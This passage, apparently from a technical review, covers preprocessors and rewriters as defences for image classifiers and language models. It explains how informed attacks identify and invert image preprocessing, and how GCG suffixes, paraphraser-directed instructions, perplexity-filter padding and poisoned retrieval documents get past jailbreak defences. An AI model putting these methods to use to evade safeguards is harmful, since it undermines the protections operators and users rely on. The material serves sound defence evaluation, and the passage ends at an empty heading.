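The rest of the gap arises because a preprocessor maps many different inputs to the same processed image. An attack that sees only labels submits many slightly different images near the boundary between two labels to find which changes bring it closer to its goal. If the preprocessor removes the difference between two of these images, the second query provides no new information. The attack also adds noise to pixels that never reach the classifier, which makes the measured change larger without helping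 to fool the classifier.

Cropping gives a simple example. A pipeline that cuts a 256-pixel square down to its central 224 pixels throws away the border. Suppose an attacker who does not know this spreads noise evenly over the whole image. The squared changes add up over 256² pixels when only 224² of them matter, so after taking the square root the total is too large by a factor of

√(256² / 224²) = 256/224 ≈ 1.14,

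or about 14%. In the experiments, the unaware attacks needed changes 8–16% larger than attacks that left the border alone. The same arithmetic for nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels gives 1,024/224, or about 4.6, and the measured factor for HopSkipJump was 4.5.

Sitawarin and colleagues also varied the query budget for QEBA, another of the four attacks, from 500 to 50,000. Its results levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the version that ignored the preprocessor never caught up with the one that accounted for it. The plateau therefore did not mark the pipeline's true limit, though a tester could reasonably have read it that way.

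### How an informed attack deals with the preprocessor

In the informed evaluation, the attacker identifies the preprocessor, searches for a successful attack image among those the model can receive, and then finds an original-size image that the preprocessor will turn into it.

To identify t, the attacker guesses and checks. The check starts with two images that differ by the smallest possible amount in a single pixel but receive different labels. The attacker can find such a pair in about 40 queries by repeatedly halving the difference between two images with different labels. The pair is so close to the boundary that almost any further change that reaches the model will give both images the same label.

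Suppose the attacker guesses that the pipeline keeps only the central 224 pixels, then alters the border of both images and submits them again. If the guess is right, the model receives the same input as before and the two images keep their different labels. If the pipeline really keeps 240 pixels, some of the alterations reach the model and at least one label will probably change. Repeating the check with new alterations makes such a wrong guess unlikely to pass. The images also keep their labels if the pipeline keeps fewer than 224 pixels, so the attacker tries smaller and smaller crops until a label changes. A binary search finds the right size quickly.

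Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on publicly hosted ImageNet classifiers, ten for each experiment. Identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, and identifying a JPEG quality setting between 50 and 100 took 70 queries. Identifying a resizer took 632 queries if its output could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels a side, but about 49 if the attacker tried only common sizes and methods. The attacker has to identify the preprocessor only once per system and can then attack any number of images. The method fails if the real preprocessor is not on the attacker's list of guesses, so an unusual or custom preprocessor would be harder to identify.

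For the search, the attacker processes the photograph first and runs an ordinary attack on the result. This works if the preprocessor is idempotent, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once:

t(t(x)) = t(x).

Resizing an image to 224 pixels changes nothing if the image is already that size. An attacker can therefore submit 224-pixel images, which pass through the preprocessor t unchanged, and run the attack as if t were not there.

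The search produces a small adversarial image, but the attacker wants a full-size one that differs as little as possible from the original photograph. For cropping, it is enough to put the original border back. Resizing is a weighted average, so it can be written as multiplication by a fixed matrix M. If x is the original photograph, xₘ = Mx its processed version and x′ₘ the adversarial image that the search found, the closest full-size image is

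x′ = x + M⁺(x′ₘ − xₘ),

where M⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of M. Many full-size images shrink to x′ₘ, and the pseudo-inverse picks the one that needs the smallest change.

For example, a resizer that averages two pixels into one has M = [½ ½], and M⁺ is a column of two ones. If the pixels are 0.2 and 0.4, the model receives 0.3. If the search finds that 0.5 fools the model, the formula adds the difference, 0.2, to each pixel. The pixels become 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.5. The size of this change is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. Raising only one pixel by 0.4 would also give the model 0.5, but the size of that change would be 0.4.

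Rounding needs a different search. Rounding is idempotent, but its output can take only certain values, so an attack cannot take small steps among them. With 4-bit colour, for example, each pixel has only 16 levels. The attacker therefore searches among the original images but applies t to each one before submitting it. This reveals which part of a random change survives the rounding. If u₁ … u_B are random directions and α is the size of the step, the attacker estimates the best direction as

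(1/B) × Σ φ(t(x + αu_b)) × u′_b,

where φ is +1 if the returned label suits the attacker and −1 if it does not, and u′_b is the direction from t(x) to t(x + αu_b). An ordinary attack would use u_b itself, most of which the rounding may have removed. The attacker then carries the estimate back through a smooth stand-in for t, much as BPDA does, and looks for a nearby original that the pipeline still mislabels.

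### What the informed attack found

The table gives the average change HopSkipJump needed to cause any wrong label, using the best settings the researchers found. The crop and resize rows use the search among processed images, and the last three rows use the variant for rounding.

| Preprocessor | Unaware attack | Informed attack | Unaware ÷ informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
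| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Rounding to 4-bit colour | 9.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 | 1.6 |

Cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing gave essentially no protection, since the informed attack needed as large a change with them as without them. Bilinear resizing made the attack harder, because the attacker has to change several source pixels to change one pixel of the result. But the required change rose from 3.6 to 6.0, less than twofold, whereas a test that ignored the preprocessing would have shown a sevenfold increase.

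JPEG compression made the classifier easier to fool, although the unaware test suggested that it made the classifier far more robust. The informed attack needed a change of only 1.5, less than half of what it took to fool the classifier alone, while the unaware attack needed 9.2. Perhaps compression had already reduced the classifier's accuracy, leaving many photographs close to a wrong label.

When the preprocessor shrank large images, knowing about it mattered more than the choice of attack algorithm. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the weakest attack that accounted for the preprocessor needed a change of 5.8, while the strongest attack that ignored it needed 16.5. Researchers usually benchmark attack algorithms on classifiers without preprocessors, and might then use the best one on a real system without checking how that system preprocesses its input. Sitawarin and colleagues argued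 that evaluators should instead test the robustness of the entire pipeline. Ignoring the preprocessor can also lead a test to understate robustness, as happened in one 2026 evaluation of a language-model pipeline.

An informed attack gives an upper limit on the change an attacker needs, and some of these limits may be loose. The search among processed images minimizes the change at the model's input size, which may not minimize the change in the original photograph. For bilinear resizing from 256 to 224 pixels, it found a change of 6.1, larger than the unaware attack's 5.1, while the variant for rounding reached 3.4. A tester who ran only the first method would have overstated the robustness despite knowing the preprocessor t fully.

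Chains of preprocessors were harder still to attack. In one test, the pipeline shrank each image from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped it to 224 and compressed it as a JPEG. To make the classifier give a particular wrong label, the QEBA attack needed a change of 283.1 when it ignored the preprocessing and 153.7 when it accounted for it. It needed 19.1 against the classifier alone. The experiment cannot show how much of the gap between 153.7 and 19.1 is real robustness and how much a better attack would remove.

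Compression by a neural network raises a similar doubt because it isn't idempotent, meaning that compressing an already compressed image changes it again. The informed attack still beat the unaware one, but by much less than for most other preprocessors. Language-model paraphrasers are likely to be worse in this respect. Paraphrasing a paraphrase usually changes it again, so an attacker cannot count on a sentence coming through unchanged.

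## Paraphrasers in front of language models, 2023 to 2024

Image researchers had largely lost faith in preprocessing by 2023, but a new attack on language models renewed interest in it. Andy Zou and colleagues had published GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the optimizer that generated the adversarial suffixes Jain and colleagues tested. GCG uses the model's gradient to shortlist token substitutions, tries them, and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. In Jain and colleagues' tests, it ran for 500 steps on two models at once and produced suffixes of 20 tokens that looked like gibberish.

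These suffixes are brittle. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) took suffixes that had broken Vicuna 98% of the time and Llama 2 51% of the time, and randomly changed some of their characters. With some kinds of change, altering a tenth of the characters cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 1%. A paraphraser should disrupt the suffixes even more, because it keeps a text's meaning but replaces its wording, and a GCG suffix has almost no meaning to keep. Jain and colleagues compared paraphrasing with image defences that passed a picture through a generative model, hoping it would recreate the picture without the attacker's noise.

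The argument doesn't extend to jailbreaks written by people, which work through their meaning. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 1,405 of these from online communities, averaging 555 tokens each. Vendors such as OpenAI had acted against known jailbreaks, but the study found that attackers could get past these safeguards by paraphrasing a jailbreak.

### How a rewriter differs from a resizer

The informed attacks on image pipelines relied on properties that a language-model rewriter lacks. Resizing multiplies an image by a fixed matrix, so an attacker can compute a full-size image that will shrink to the desired one, but no formula gives the sentence that a paraphraser will turn into a chosen string. Pixel values can also change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can use gradients from a differentiable approximation of the preprocessor. Text changes by whole tokens, so an optimizer has to try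 many substitutions and see which ones help.

A paraphraser that samples its output returns a different text on each run. An attacker can average over the runs, as in expectation over transformation, but each run requires a language model to generate a whole passage.

All of this favours the defender, but a paraphraser also follows instructions, which favours the attacker. It receives the user's text through the same channel as the operator's instruction to paraphrase it, so it may follow directions contained in that text. An image resizer doesn't have this weakness because it treats every pixel as data.

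Unlike a resizer, a rewriter can also refuse to process an input. Refusal stops some attacks, but the operator then has to decide how the pipeline should handle refusals. If the pipeline passes "I'm sorry" along, the target model receives that text as the user's message.

Some rewriters fail without refusing. In one experiment in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), GPT-4o was used as the paraphraser with a task prompt recommended in earlier work, but it kept returning the same sentence about the date of its training data. It began to paraphrase only after the researchers wrote a new prompt. In a jailbreak test, a rewriter with this fault could look like a perfect defence because it would keep every attack from reaching the target model. It would also block every harmless question, so testers need to read the rewritten text as well as the final answers.

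### What the ChatGPT paraphraser achieved

Jain and colleagues paraphrased with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), using a one-line instruction, a temperature of 0.7 (which allows some randomness in word choice), and a limit of 100 tokens per paraphrase. GCG had optimized the suffixes on two of the target models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, but not on the third, Alpaca-7B. The table gives the ASR for each model.

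| Target model | Request with suffix | Request with suffix, paraphrased | Plain request, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

The first two columns alone understate how well paraphrasing worked on Guanaco, where it was nearly as effective as on Vicuna. The last column shows that Guanaco complied with 31% of harmful requests when nobody attacked it, so the suffix had added 65 percentage points and the paraphraser removed 63 of them. Paraphrasing did little on Alpaca because that model lacked safety training, which a defence against suffixes cannot supply. The suffix had added only one point there, so the paraphraser had almost nothing to remove.

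Alpaca's rate still fell seven points below its rate for plain requests. Jain and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's occasional refusals to paraphrase. A fourth column, for plain requests after paraphrasing, would make the result easier to interpret by separating the effect of those refusals from the effect of losing the suffix.

The judge used a crude rule that counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about thirty phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". A harmful answer containing the word "illegal" would count as a failure, and a harmless but confused reply to a garbled paraphrase could count as a success. This rule probably does not explain the large drop on Vicuna, but it could explain differences of a few points.

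Paraphrasing also worsened answers to harmless instructions. Jain and colleagues measured this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare each answer with one from a reference model and reports how often the tested model wins. Performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. The researchers attributed part of the loss to ChatGPT sometimes answering the instruction instead of paraphrasing it. The 100-token limit may also have cut details from long instructions. The researchers expected larger losses on prompts that contain worked examples for the model to imitate.

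Because paraphrasing can degrade answers, the researchers thought a paraphraser would be most useful behind a detector, such as a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and gibberish scores high. One version of their filter checked each stretch of ten tokens and caught every GCG suffix, but it also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average. Rejecting that many would be unacceptable in a real service, whereas paraphrasing them would only make some of the answers worse.

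### Retokenization

Jain and colleagues also wanted a milder intervention that leaves the user's words unchanged. They chose retokenization, which randomly skips some of the merges a tokenizer normally uses to build longer tokens from smaller ones. Each run splits the text differently, and the longer token sequence takes up more of the context window.

Their retokenization results include the comparison missing for paraphrasing. The table shows the ASR with normal tokenization and with 40% of merges skipped, the best setting they found for Vicuna and Guanaco.

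| Target model | Plain, normal | Plain, retokenized | Suffix, normal | Suffix, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 6% | 11% | 79% | 52% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 33% | 95% | 52% |
| Falcon | 78% | 73% | 70% | 78% |

The suffix's own contribution is the suffix rate minus the plain rate. Retokenization reduced it from 73 points to 41 on Vicuna and from 64 to 19 on Guanaco. The suffix rate on Vicuna fell by only 27 points because the plain rate rose by five. An operator would care about the suffix rate, while a researcher testing whether retokenization disrupts suffixes needs the difference. On Falcon, for which GCG had not optimized the suffix, requests with the suffix succeeded less often than plain requests until retokenization was applied.

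Retokenization protected the models much less than paraphrasing did and did not clearly do less harm to response quality. It lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval win rate from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

The adaptive test used a suffix of single characters separated by spaces, which retokenization cannot break up any further. With 40% of merges skipped, this suffix had an 11% success rate on Vicuna, no better than a plain request. But with normal tokenization it had succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 79% for the original suffix. Because the attack was already weak without the defence, its failure is poor evidence that the defence would withstand a competent adaptive attacker.

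### An attack on the paraphraser itself

An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can find a string that breaks the target model, then find an input that makes the paraphraser write that string. Jain and colleagues tested the second step by using GCG to make an open model reproduce ten adversarial tokens. They identify the model as Llama-2-7B-chat in their main text but as Vicuna-7B in the appendix, which includes a full example. The input was a long passage of apparent gibberish.

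This shows that an ordinary optimizer can control what a paraphraser writes, but Jain and colleagues did not report how often the method works or what a target model did with the paraphraser's output. A paraphraser that samples its words might not return the same ten tokens on the next run, and a perplexity filter would probably flag a long stretch of gibberish.

The method also needs the paraphraser's parameters, which an attacker on a commercial service would not have. Jain and colleagues expected an attack without them, known as a gray-box attack, to be much harder. They prioritized this case partly because Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret parameters. Years of research on images had also shown that perfect white-box robustness is out of reach, so researchers would learn little from breaking another image defence. They could still learn from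 attacking text defences, because the available optimizers performed poorly even against a perplexity filter.

They did not claim that the advantage would last. They wrote that text optimizers might improve quickly, and they left open whether an attack made on a stand-in paraphraser would transfer to a secret one. Even so, an evaluation that considered only white-box attackers would exaggerate the danger from most users of a hosted service. Their experiments covered only attackers who control the paraphraser with an optimizer, although a paraphraser also responds to plain language.

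### The Purple Problem

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) tested defences with plain language. In nearly every jailbreak test, people can disagree about whether a harmful output means that the defence failed to enforce its definition of harm or that the definition was wrong. The paper removed this difficulty by defining an output as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple", with or without a capital P. A text search can decide every case, so any failure is a failure of enforcement.

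With ChatGPT's help, the researchers wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word, then trained three 7-billion-parameter models to answer without it. The trained models avoided the word on all 285 test questions, but at most 3.5% of the time when adversarial suffixes from GCG were added. Following Jain and colleagues, the researchers next used ChatGPT to paraphrase prompts before they reached the trained models. They report how often the defence held, and the ASR is 100% minus that figure.

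| Target model | Static suffix, paraphrased | Input that took account of the paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT (an instruction-tuned Llama) | 0.0% | 89.8% |
| Vicuna | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama-2-chat | 0.4% | 82.1% |

A test that used only static suffixes would have shown an almost perfect defence. The adaptive input combined the question, a suffix that worked on the target model, and plain-language instructions for the paraphraser, ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues had full access to the target models but not to ChatGPT's parameters, and they did not need an optimizer to get past the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues had expected this gray-box access to make an attack much harder.

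They did know that the pipeline contained a paraphraser and what instruction it had received. A company could keep both facts secret, though an attacker who suspects a paraphraser can try several wordings and see which work. The attack also failed against Vicuna more than a third of the time, so ChatGPT did not pass every suffix through intact.

The attack may have been easier because "purple" is harmless. ChatGPT has no reason to refuse to paraphrase a question about a colour, but it sometimes refused the harmful requests in the 2023 tests. The Purple Problem therefore tests whether a paraphraser removes suffixes, but not how much protection its safety training adds. A real harmful request might have got through less often. The main weakness would remain, because once a paraphraser agrees to copy a string, the attacker's purpose makes no difference.

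Kim and colleagues also defeated a perplexity filter by adding enough ordinary prose to make the whole input look more natural than a normal question. The attack succeeded between 75.8% and 100% of the time. Padding lowers the average for the whole input but doesn't change the score of the ten tokens where the suffix sits, so this result contradicts Jain and colleagues' more favourable results less directly than it seems to. A filter that checks short stretches would still detect the gibberish, but it would also flag more legitimate requests.

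In the Purple Problem, where a model must not output the word "purple", no attack on the input can defeat a filter that rejects every output containing the word. Kim and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat output filters as a baseline. Outside the Purple Problem, an output filter can be no better than its definition of harm. When Kim and colleagues used the classifier from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, as an output filter, it rejected 64.3% of Llama-2-chat's answers to reading-comprehension questions.

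### Random copies and a majority vote

SmoothLLM, Robey and colleagues' own defence, exploits the brittleness of suffixes without using another language model to rewrite the input. It makes N copies of the user's input and randomly changes q per cent of the characters in each, spreading the changes over the whole input because a suffix could be anywhere. The target model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the others.

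Voting helps if a single changed copy usually defeats the attack. Let α be the probability that one copy does not produce a jailbreak. The probability that the defence succeeds is then

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, α = 0.8 gives 99.4%. But α = 0.4 gives only 36.7%, which is worse than a single copy. The vote amplifies whichever result is already more likely.

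To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning the attack fails if k or more of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. The average attack on Llama 2 was 168 characters long, with 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters alters 16, of which about nine are in the suffix on average. If k is 8, about 78% of copies have at least eight suffix characters changed, after allowing for random replacements that match the original. A vote over ten copies then raises the probability of a successful defence to about 99%.

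SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than the one randomized smoothing gives an image classifier, which covers every change up to a certain size. It covers only k-unstable attacks, and the operator can't know in advance whether the next attack will be k-unstable. The definition also excludes jailbreaks that have no suffix.

Even for suffixes the assumption is too neat. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured the ASR on Llama 2 and Vicuna as more characters changed and found a gradual decline where the assumption requires a sudden drop to zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with random single-character changes, the fitted curve was

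ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives about 4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. In the example above, setting ε to 0.05 lowers α from about 78% to 74% and the result of the vote from 99% to just under 98%. The drop is small because the vote can still come out right when a few copies fail. They set k and ε from tests on particular attacks and particular models of at most 7 billion parameters. Like the original guarantee, the revised one does not cover an attacker who adapts to the random copies.

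In Robey and colleagues' experiments, SmoothLLM with more than six copies and random character swaps reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With only two copies, the rate fell from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. The defence did less well against PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes jailbreaks in ordinary prose and refines them using the target's replies. PAIR's success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. This is roughly what one would expect, because PAIR relies on meaning and a model can usually still interpret a sentence with a few wrong letters.

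Changing more characters would disrupt such a sentence more, but it would also disrupt harmless questions. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. With 20% changed, the target model often replied that the question was a jumble of unrelated words, which several common judges count as a jailbreak. With few copies, the measured ASR therefore sometimes rose as more characters were changed. SmoothLLM also needs a judge for its own vote, so an inaccurate judge can weaken the defence as well as distort the evaluation.

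Robey and colleagues recognized that SmoothLLM needed an adaptive test. GCG cannot follow a gradient through random character changes, so they built a differentiable substitute that adds the randomness at the token level, optimized suffixes against it and tested them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes did no better than ones made for an undefended model. The researchers took this as evidence of robustness, but Tramèr and colleagues had treated a similar result for an image defence as a sign that the adaptive attack was weak. The result is consistent with both explanations, because a substitute that resembled SmoothLLM more closely might have produced stronger suffixes.

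The SmoothLLM paper also argued that defending takes far fewer queries than attacking, since GCG needs about 256,000 to produce a suffix and SmoothLLM rarely needs more than 20 to answer an input. But the defender's total grows with traffic. With ten copies, SmoothLLM makes nine extra queries for every request, including legitimate ones, so after about 28,000 requests it has added more queries than one GCG run uses. The attacker can also reuse a suffix that works.

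Robey and colleagues suggested replacing the random characters with paraphrases, which would disturb harmless questions less. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) did this using several transformations that preserve meaning and a component trained to choose among them. It reported a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance than the other defences it compared, on three models and against three attacks. Perplexity filtering, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM have since become common baselines, and *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still used all three.

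Researchers still separate static from adaptive tests, though they disagree about what an adaptive test must include. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) calls adaptive attacks the more rigorous test but holds that only black-box methods such as PAIR can be adapted to a defence without a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues had already got past image preprocessors without usable gradients by replacing them with smooth approximations. A good approximation is harder to build for text, and Robey and colleagues' attempt brought no improvement, but one failed attempt is weak grounds for excluding gradient-based attacks.

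## Rewriters added for quality: image generation, query refinement and search, 2023 to 2026

Jain, Robey and their colleagues altered the user's text to stop attacks. Other developers rewrite the text to get better results, because a short request often leaves out details that an image generator or search system needs. These rewriters also change which attacks reach the target model, even if nobody designed or tested them for security.

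### How ChatGPT wrote prompts for DALL·E 3

In 2023 OpenAI added its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, expanded each user's request into a more detailed prompt for the generator. *DEsignBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asked for little gray penguins selling ice cream on a beach. In the expanded prompt, one penguin climbed a ladder, another cooled itself with a tiny fan, and a third bargained with a seagull. Expanded prompts also improved the images from competing generators such as SDXL and Midjourney.

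Expansion is a nuisance when a designer wants to change only one word of a prompt. Lin and colleagues found that users could turn it off by asking ChatGPT to repeat their prompt exactly. Users therefore have some control over the rewriter t, so an evaluator should test the pipeline both with the default expansion and with t(x) as close to x as a user can make it. They describe the request as a tool for ordinary design work, which does not show that it also turned off ChatGPT's safety edits.

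Microsoft's Azure cloud service rewrites every DALL·E 3 prompt by default and returns the revised prompt with the image. Testers can therefore see whether an attack failed in the rewriter or the generator, but attackers can too.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists rewriting as one of several safeguards, which also include refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers that check the user's messages, blocklists, and a classifier that checks the finished image. ChatGPT's rewrites were supposed to remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects in generic terms, and add details about people the user had left vague. The added details were meant to make the images more diverse, because the generator tended to draw people who looked white, female and young.

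Removing a name from the prompt did not always keep the person out of the image. In examples from an early version, the rewriter replaced a basketball star's name with "a professional basketball player" and a head of state's name with "a political leader", but the generator sometimes still drew a public figure. The edit may have made the request harder to block, because a blocklist applied to the rewritten prompt would no longer have found the name.

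OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and an output classifier. It then tested the system on 500 prompts from early users that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image-generation component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced other images. These figures do not isolate the effect of rewriting, because some of the prompts might not have produced a public figure anyway.

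The rewriter also damaged harmless requests. One early rewrite of a scene about tiny potato kings added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens. Adding a second rewriting stage improved compliance with OpenAI's guidelines for describing people, raising the score on an internal scale from 64.0 to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model. But OpenAI launched without the second stage, citing latency, performance and user experience.

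### Image generators that reason about the request

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation directly into GPT-4o (*Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). This makes the boundary between rewriter and target model less clear. ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, has a thinking mode that works on the user's prompt with reasoning and web search before producing the final image. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained this mode to turn adversarial requests into safe ones.

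OpenAI tested both modes with the same 3,112 adversarial prompts, running them more than once in thinking mode. It used an automated grader to identify which images broke its rules, and calculated how many of those its prompt and image checks would catch.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the checks caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
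| Rule-breaking images missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode reduced rule-breaking images by more than two-thirds but barely changed how many got past the checks. If the checks had still caught 96.1% of rule-breaking images, they would have missed only about 0.26% of all images. Thinking mode probably prevented mostly the obvious violations, which the checks would have caught anyway. The prompt check alone caught 77.2% of the rule-breaking cases in standard mode but 47.8% in thinking mode. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a rewriter and a filter separately and multiply their failure rates.

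OpenAI did not adapt the prompts to thinking mode, so the test does not measure what an attacker could achieve by studying how that mode transforms requests. Because all the prompts were adversarial, the results also do not show how often thinking mode altered harmless ones.

### A refiner trained on the target model's answers

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Capability and Robustness of Large Language Models*, trained a single rewriter to improve ordinary answers and resist jailbreaks. Their "refiner" is a language model with 2 billion parameters. It first learned from pairs of original and improved prompts, then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns to produce those that earn a higher reward. The refiner rewrote a prompt, the target model answered the rewritten version, and two other models scored the answer. The training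 set contained both ordinary prompts and jailbreaks. For an original prompt x and an answer y, the reward was

R(x, y) = λ × R_q(x, y) + (1 − λ) × R_s(x, y).

R_q is a quality score, and R_s is the probability that the answer is safe, as estimated by the safety classifier Llama Guard 2. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and added a penalty that kept the refiner close to its earlier behaviour. The quality model compared the answer with the original prompt. If it had used the rewritten prompt, the refiner could have earned a high reward by replacing a difficult question with an easy one.

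The equal weights do not give the two scores equal influence, because R_s cannot exceed 1, while the average quality scores in the experiments ranged from below 2 to above 5. In an invented example, one rewrite of a jailbreak produces a harmful answer that scores 4 for quality and 0.1 for safety, while another produces a refusal that scores 2 and 1. The rewards are 2.05 and 1.5, so training would favour the harmful answer. Whether this happened depends on how the quality model scored harmful answers. When Huang and colleagues used the same rewards to train Llama 2 itself, without a refiner, its average ASR rose from 24.0% to 30.0%, which is consistent with the concern.

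The next table compares each target model alone, with a GPT-3.5 paraphraser based on Jain and colleagues' method, and with the refiner. The ASR is the average over four attacks for the first two models and three for the others, with 50 harmful requests per attack. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, with a version of GPT-4 as the reference model.

| Target model | ASR: alone | ASR: paraphraser | ASR: refiner | Win rate: alone | Win rate: paraphraser | Win rate: refiner |
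|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 71.5% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 24.0% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.0% | 6.7% | 11.3% | 11.6% | 9.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 47.9% | 42.7% | 55.4% |

The paraphraser stopped more attacks than the refiner on every model, but it lowered every win rate. The refiner stopped nearly as many attacks on three of the models and clearly improved the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, though it had not trained with either. Its effects on the win rates of Vicuna and Llama 2 were within the reported margins of error. The refiner's answers were 28–55% longer than those of the target models alone, so some of the judge's preference may reflect length.

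Reinforcement learning made the refiner safer with Llama 2, where the average attack success rate fell from 18.5% to 10.5%, but not with Vicuna, where it rose from 41.0% to 42.0%.

None of the attacks was adaptive. Huang and colleagues created them against the undefended models, then replayed them with the refiner in place. One attack, ReNeLLM, which hides harmful requests in tasks such as completing code, was absent from the refiner's training data, so it tests how the refiner handles an unfamiliar attack, but the attacker still knew nothing about the refiner. An adaptive test would have been fairly easy, since PAIR needs only the target's replies and could have been run against the whole pipeline. Kim and colleagues' adaptive inputs defeated a paraphraser that had stopped nearly every static suffix, so the low rates in the table may not hold against an attacker who knows about the refiner.

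### When the rewriter changes the query but not the attack

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who plants one document in a search system's collection and wants the system to retrieve it for an expected query. The system converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the five documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. The attacker adds a short string of tokens optimized to bring the document's embedding closer to the query's.

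If q is the query, d the planted document and E the embedding model, the similarity without a rewriter is cos(E(q), E(d)), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. With a rewriter it becomes

cos(E(t(q)), E(d)).

Paraphrasing changes the query but not the document, and it stops the attack if five other documents match the new query better than that document does.

Chang and colleagues compared three conditions on 11 standard retrieval datasets. In the first, the attacker optimized a document for the original query, and the system used that query unchanged. In the second, a paraphrasing model produced five versions of each query, and they averaged the results. In the third, the attacker expected paraphrasing and optimized the document for several paraphrases together. The researchers tested that document on different paraphrases, so the attacker could not succeed by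 fitting the exact test wording.

Chang and colleagues measured how often the planted document appeared among the top five results. Paraphrasing typically reduced this rate by less than 10%, and it remained above 90% on eight datasets. They single out MSMARCO and TREC-COVID as having larger drops, although the rate on MSMARCO fell only from 69.8% to 67.9%. On TREC-COVID, it ended at around 44%.

The adaptive attack matched or exceeded the original result on every dataset. On SciDocs it raised the rate under paraphrasing from 95.8% to 97.6%, and on MSMARCO it reached 79.1%, nearly ten points above the rate without paraphrasing. One possible reason is that optimizing for several wordings produces a document that matches what they have in common, which may be a better target than any single wording.

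The method closely resembles expectation over transformation, which image attackers used against random preprocessors. Chang and colleagues maximized the document's similarity to the average embedding of the paraphrases. If u₁ … uₘ are the paraphrases' embeddings, each scaled to length 1, ū is their average and v is the document's embedding, then

(1/m) × Σ cos(uᵢ, v) = |ū| × cos(ū, v).

The length |ū| does not depend on the document, so maximizing similarity to the average embedding also maximizes the average similarity. The attacker can compute the average embedding once and optimize against it as if it were a single query.

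The attack can fail even when the system retrieves the planted document. In one test with a GPT-4o agent, the system retrieved it every time, but the agent ran the attacker's code in only 4% of runs. Chang and colleagues also tested a general paraphraser as a defence. A commercial query rewriter that adds or removes search terms might change the query more than the paraphraser did, but one that changes it too much will also miss the documents the user needs.

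### Preserving intent and removing attacks

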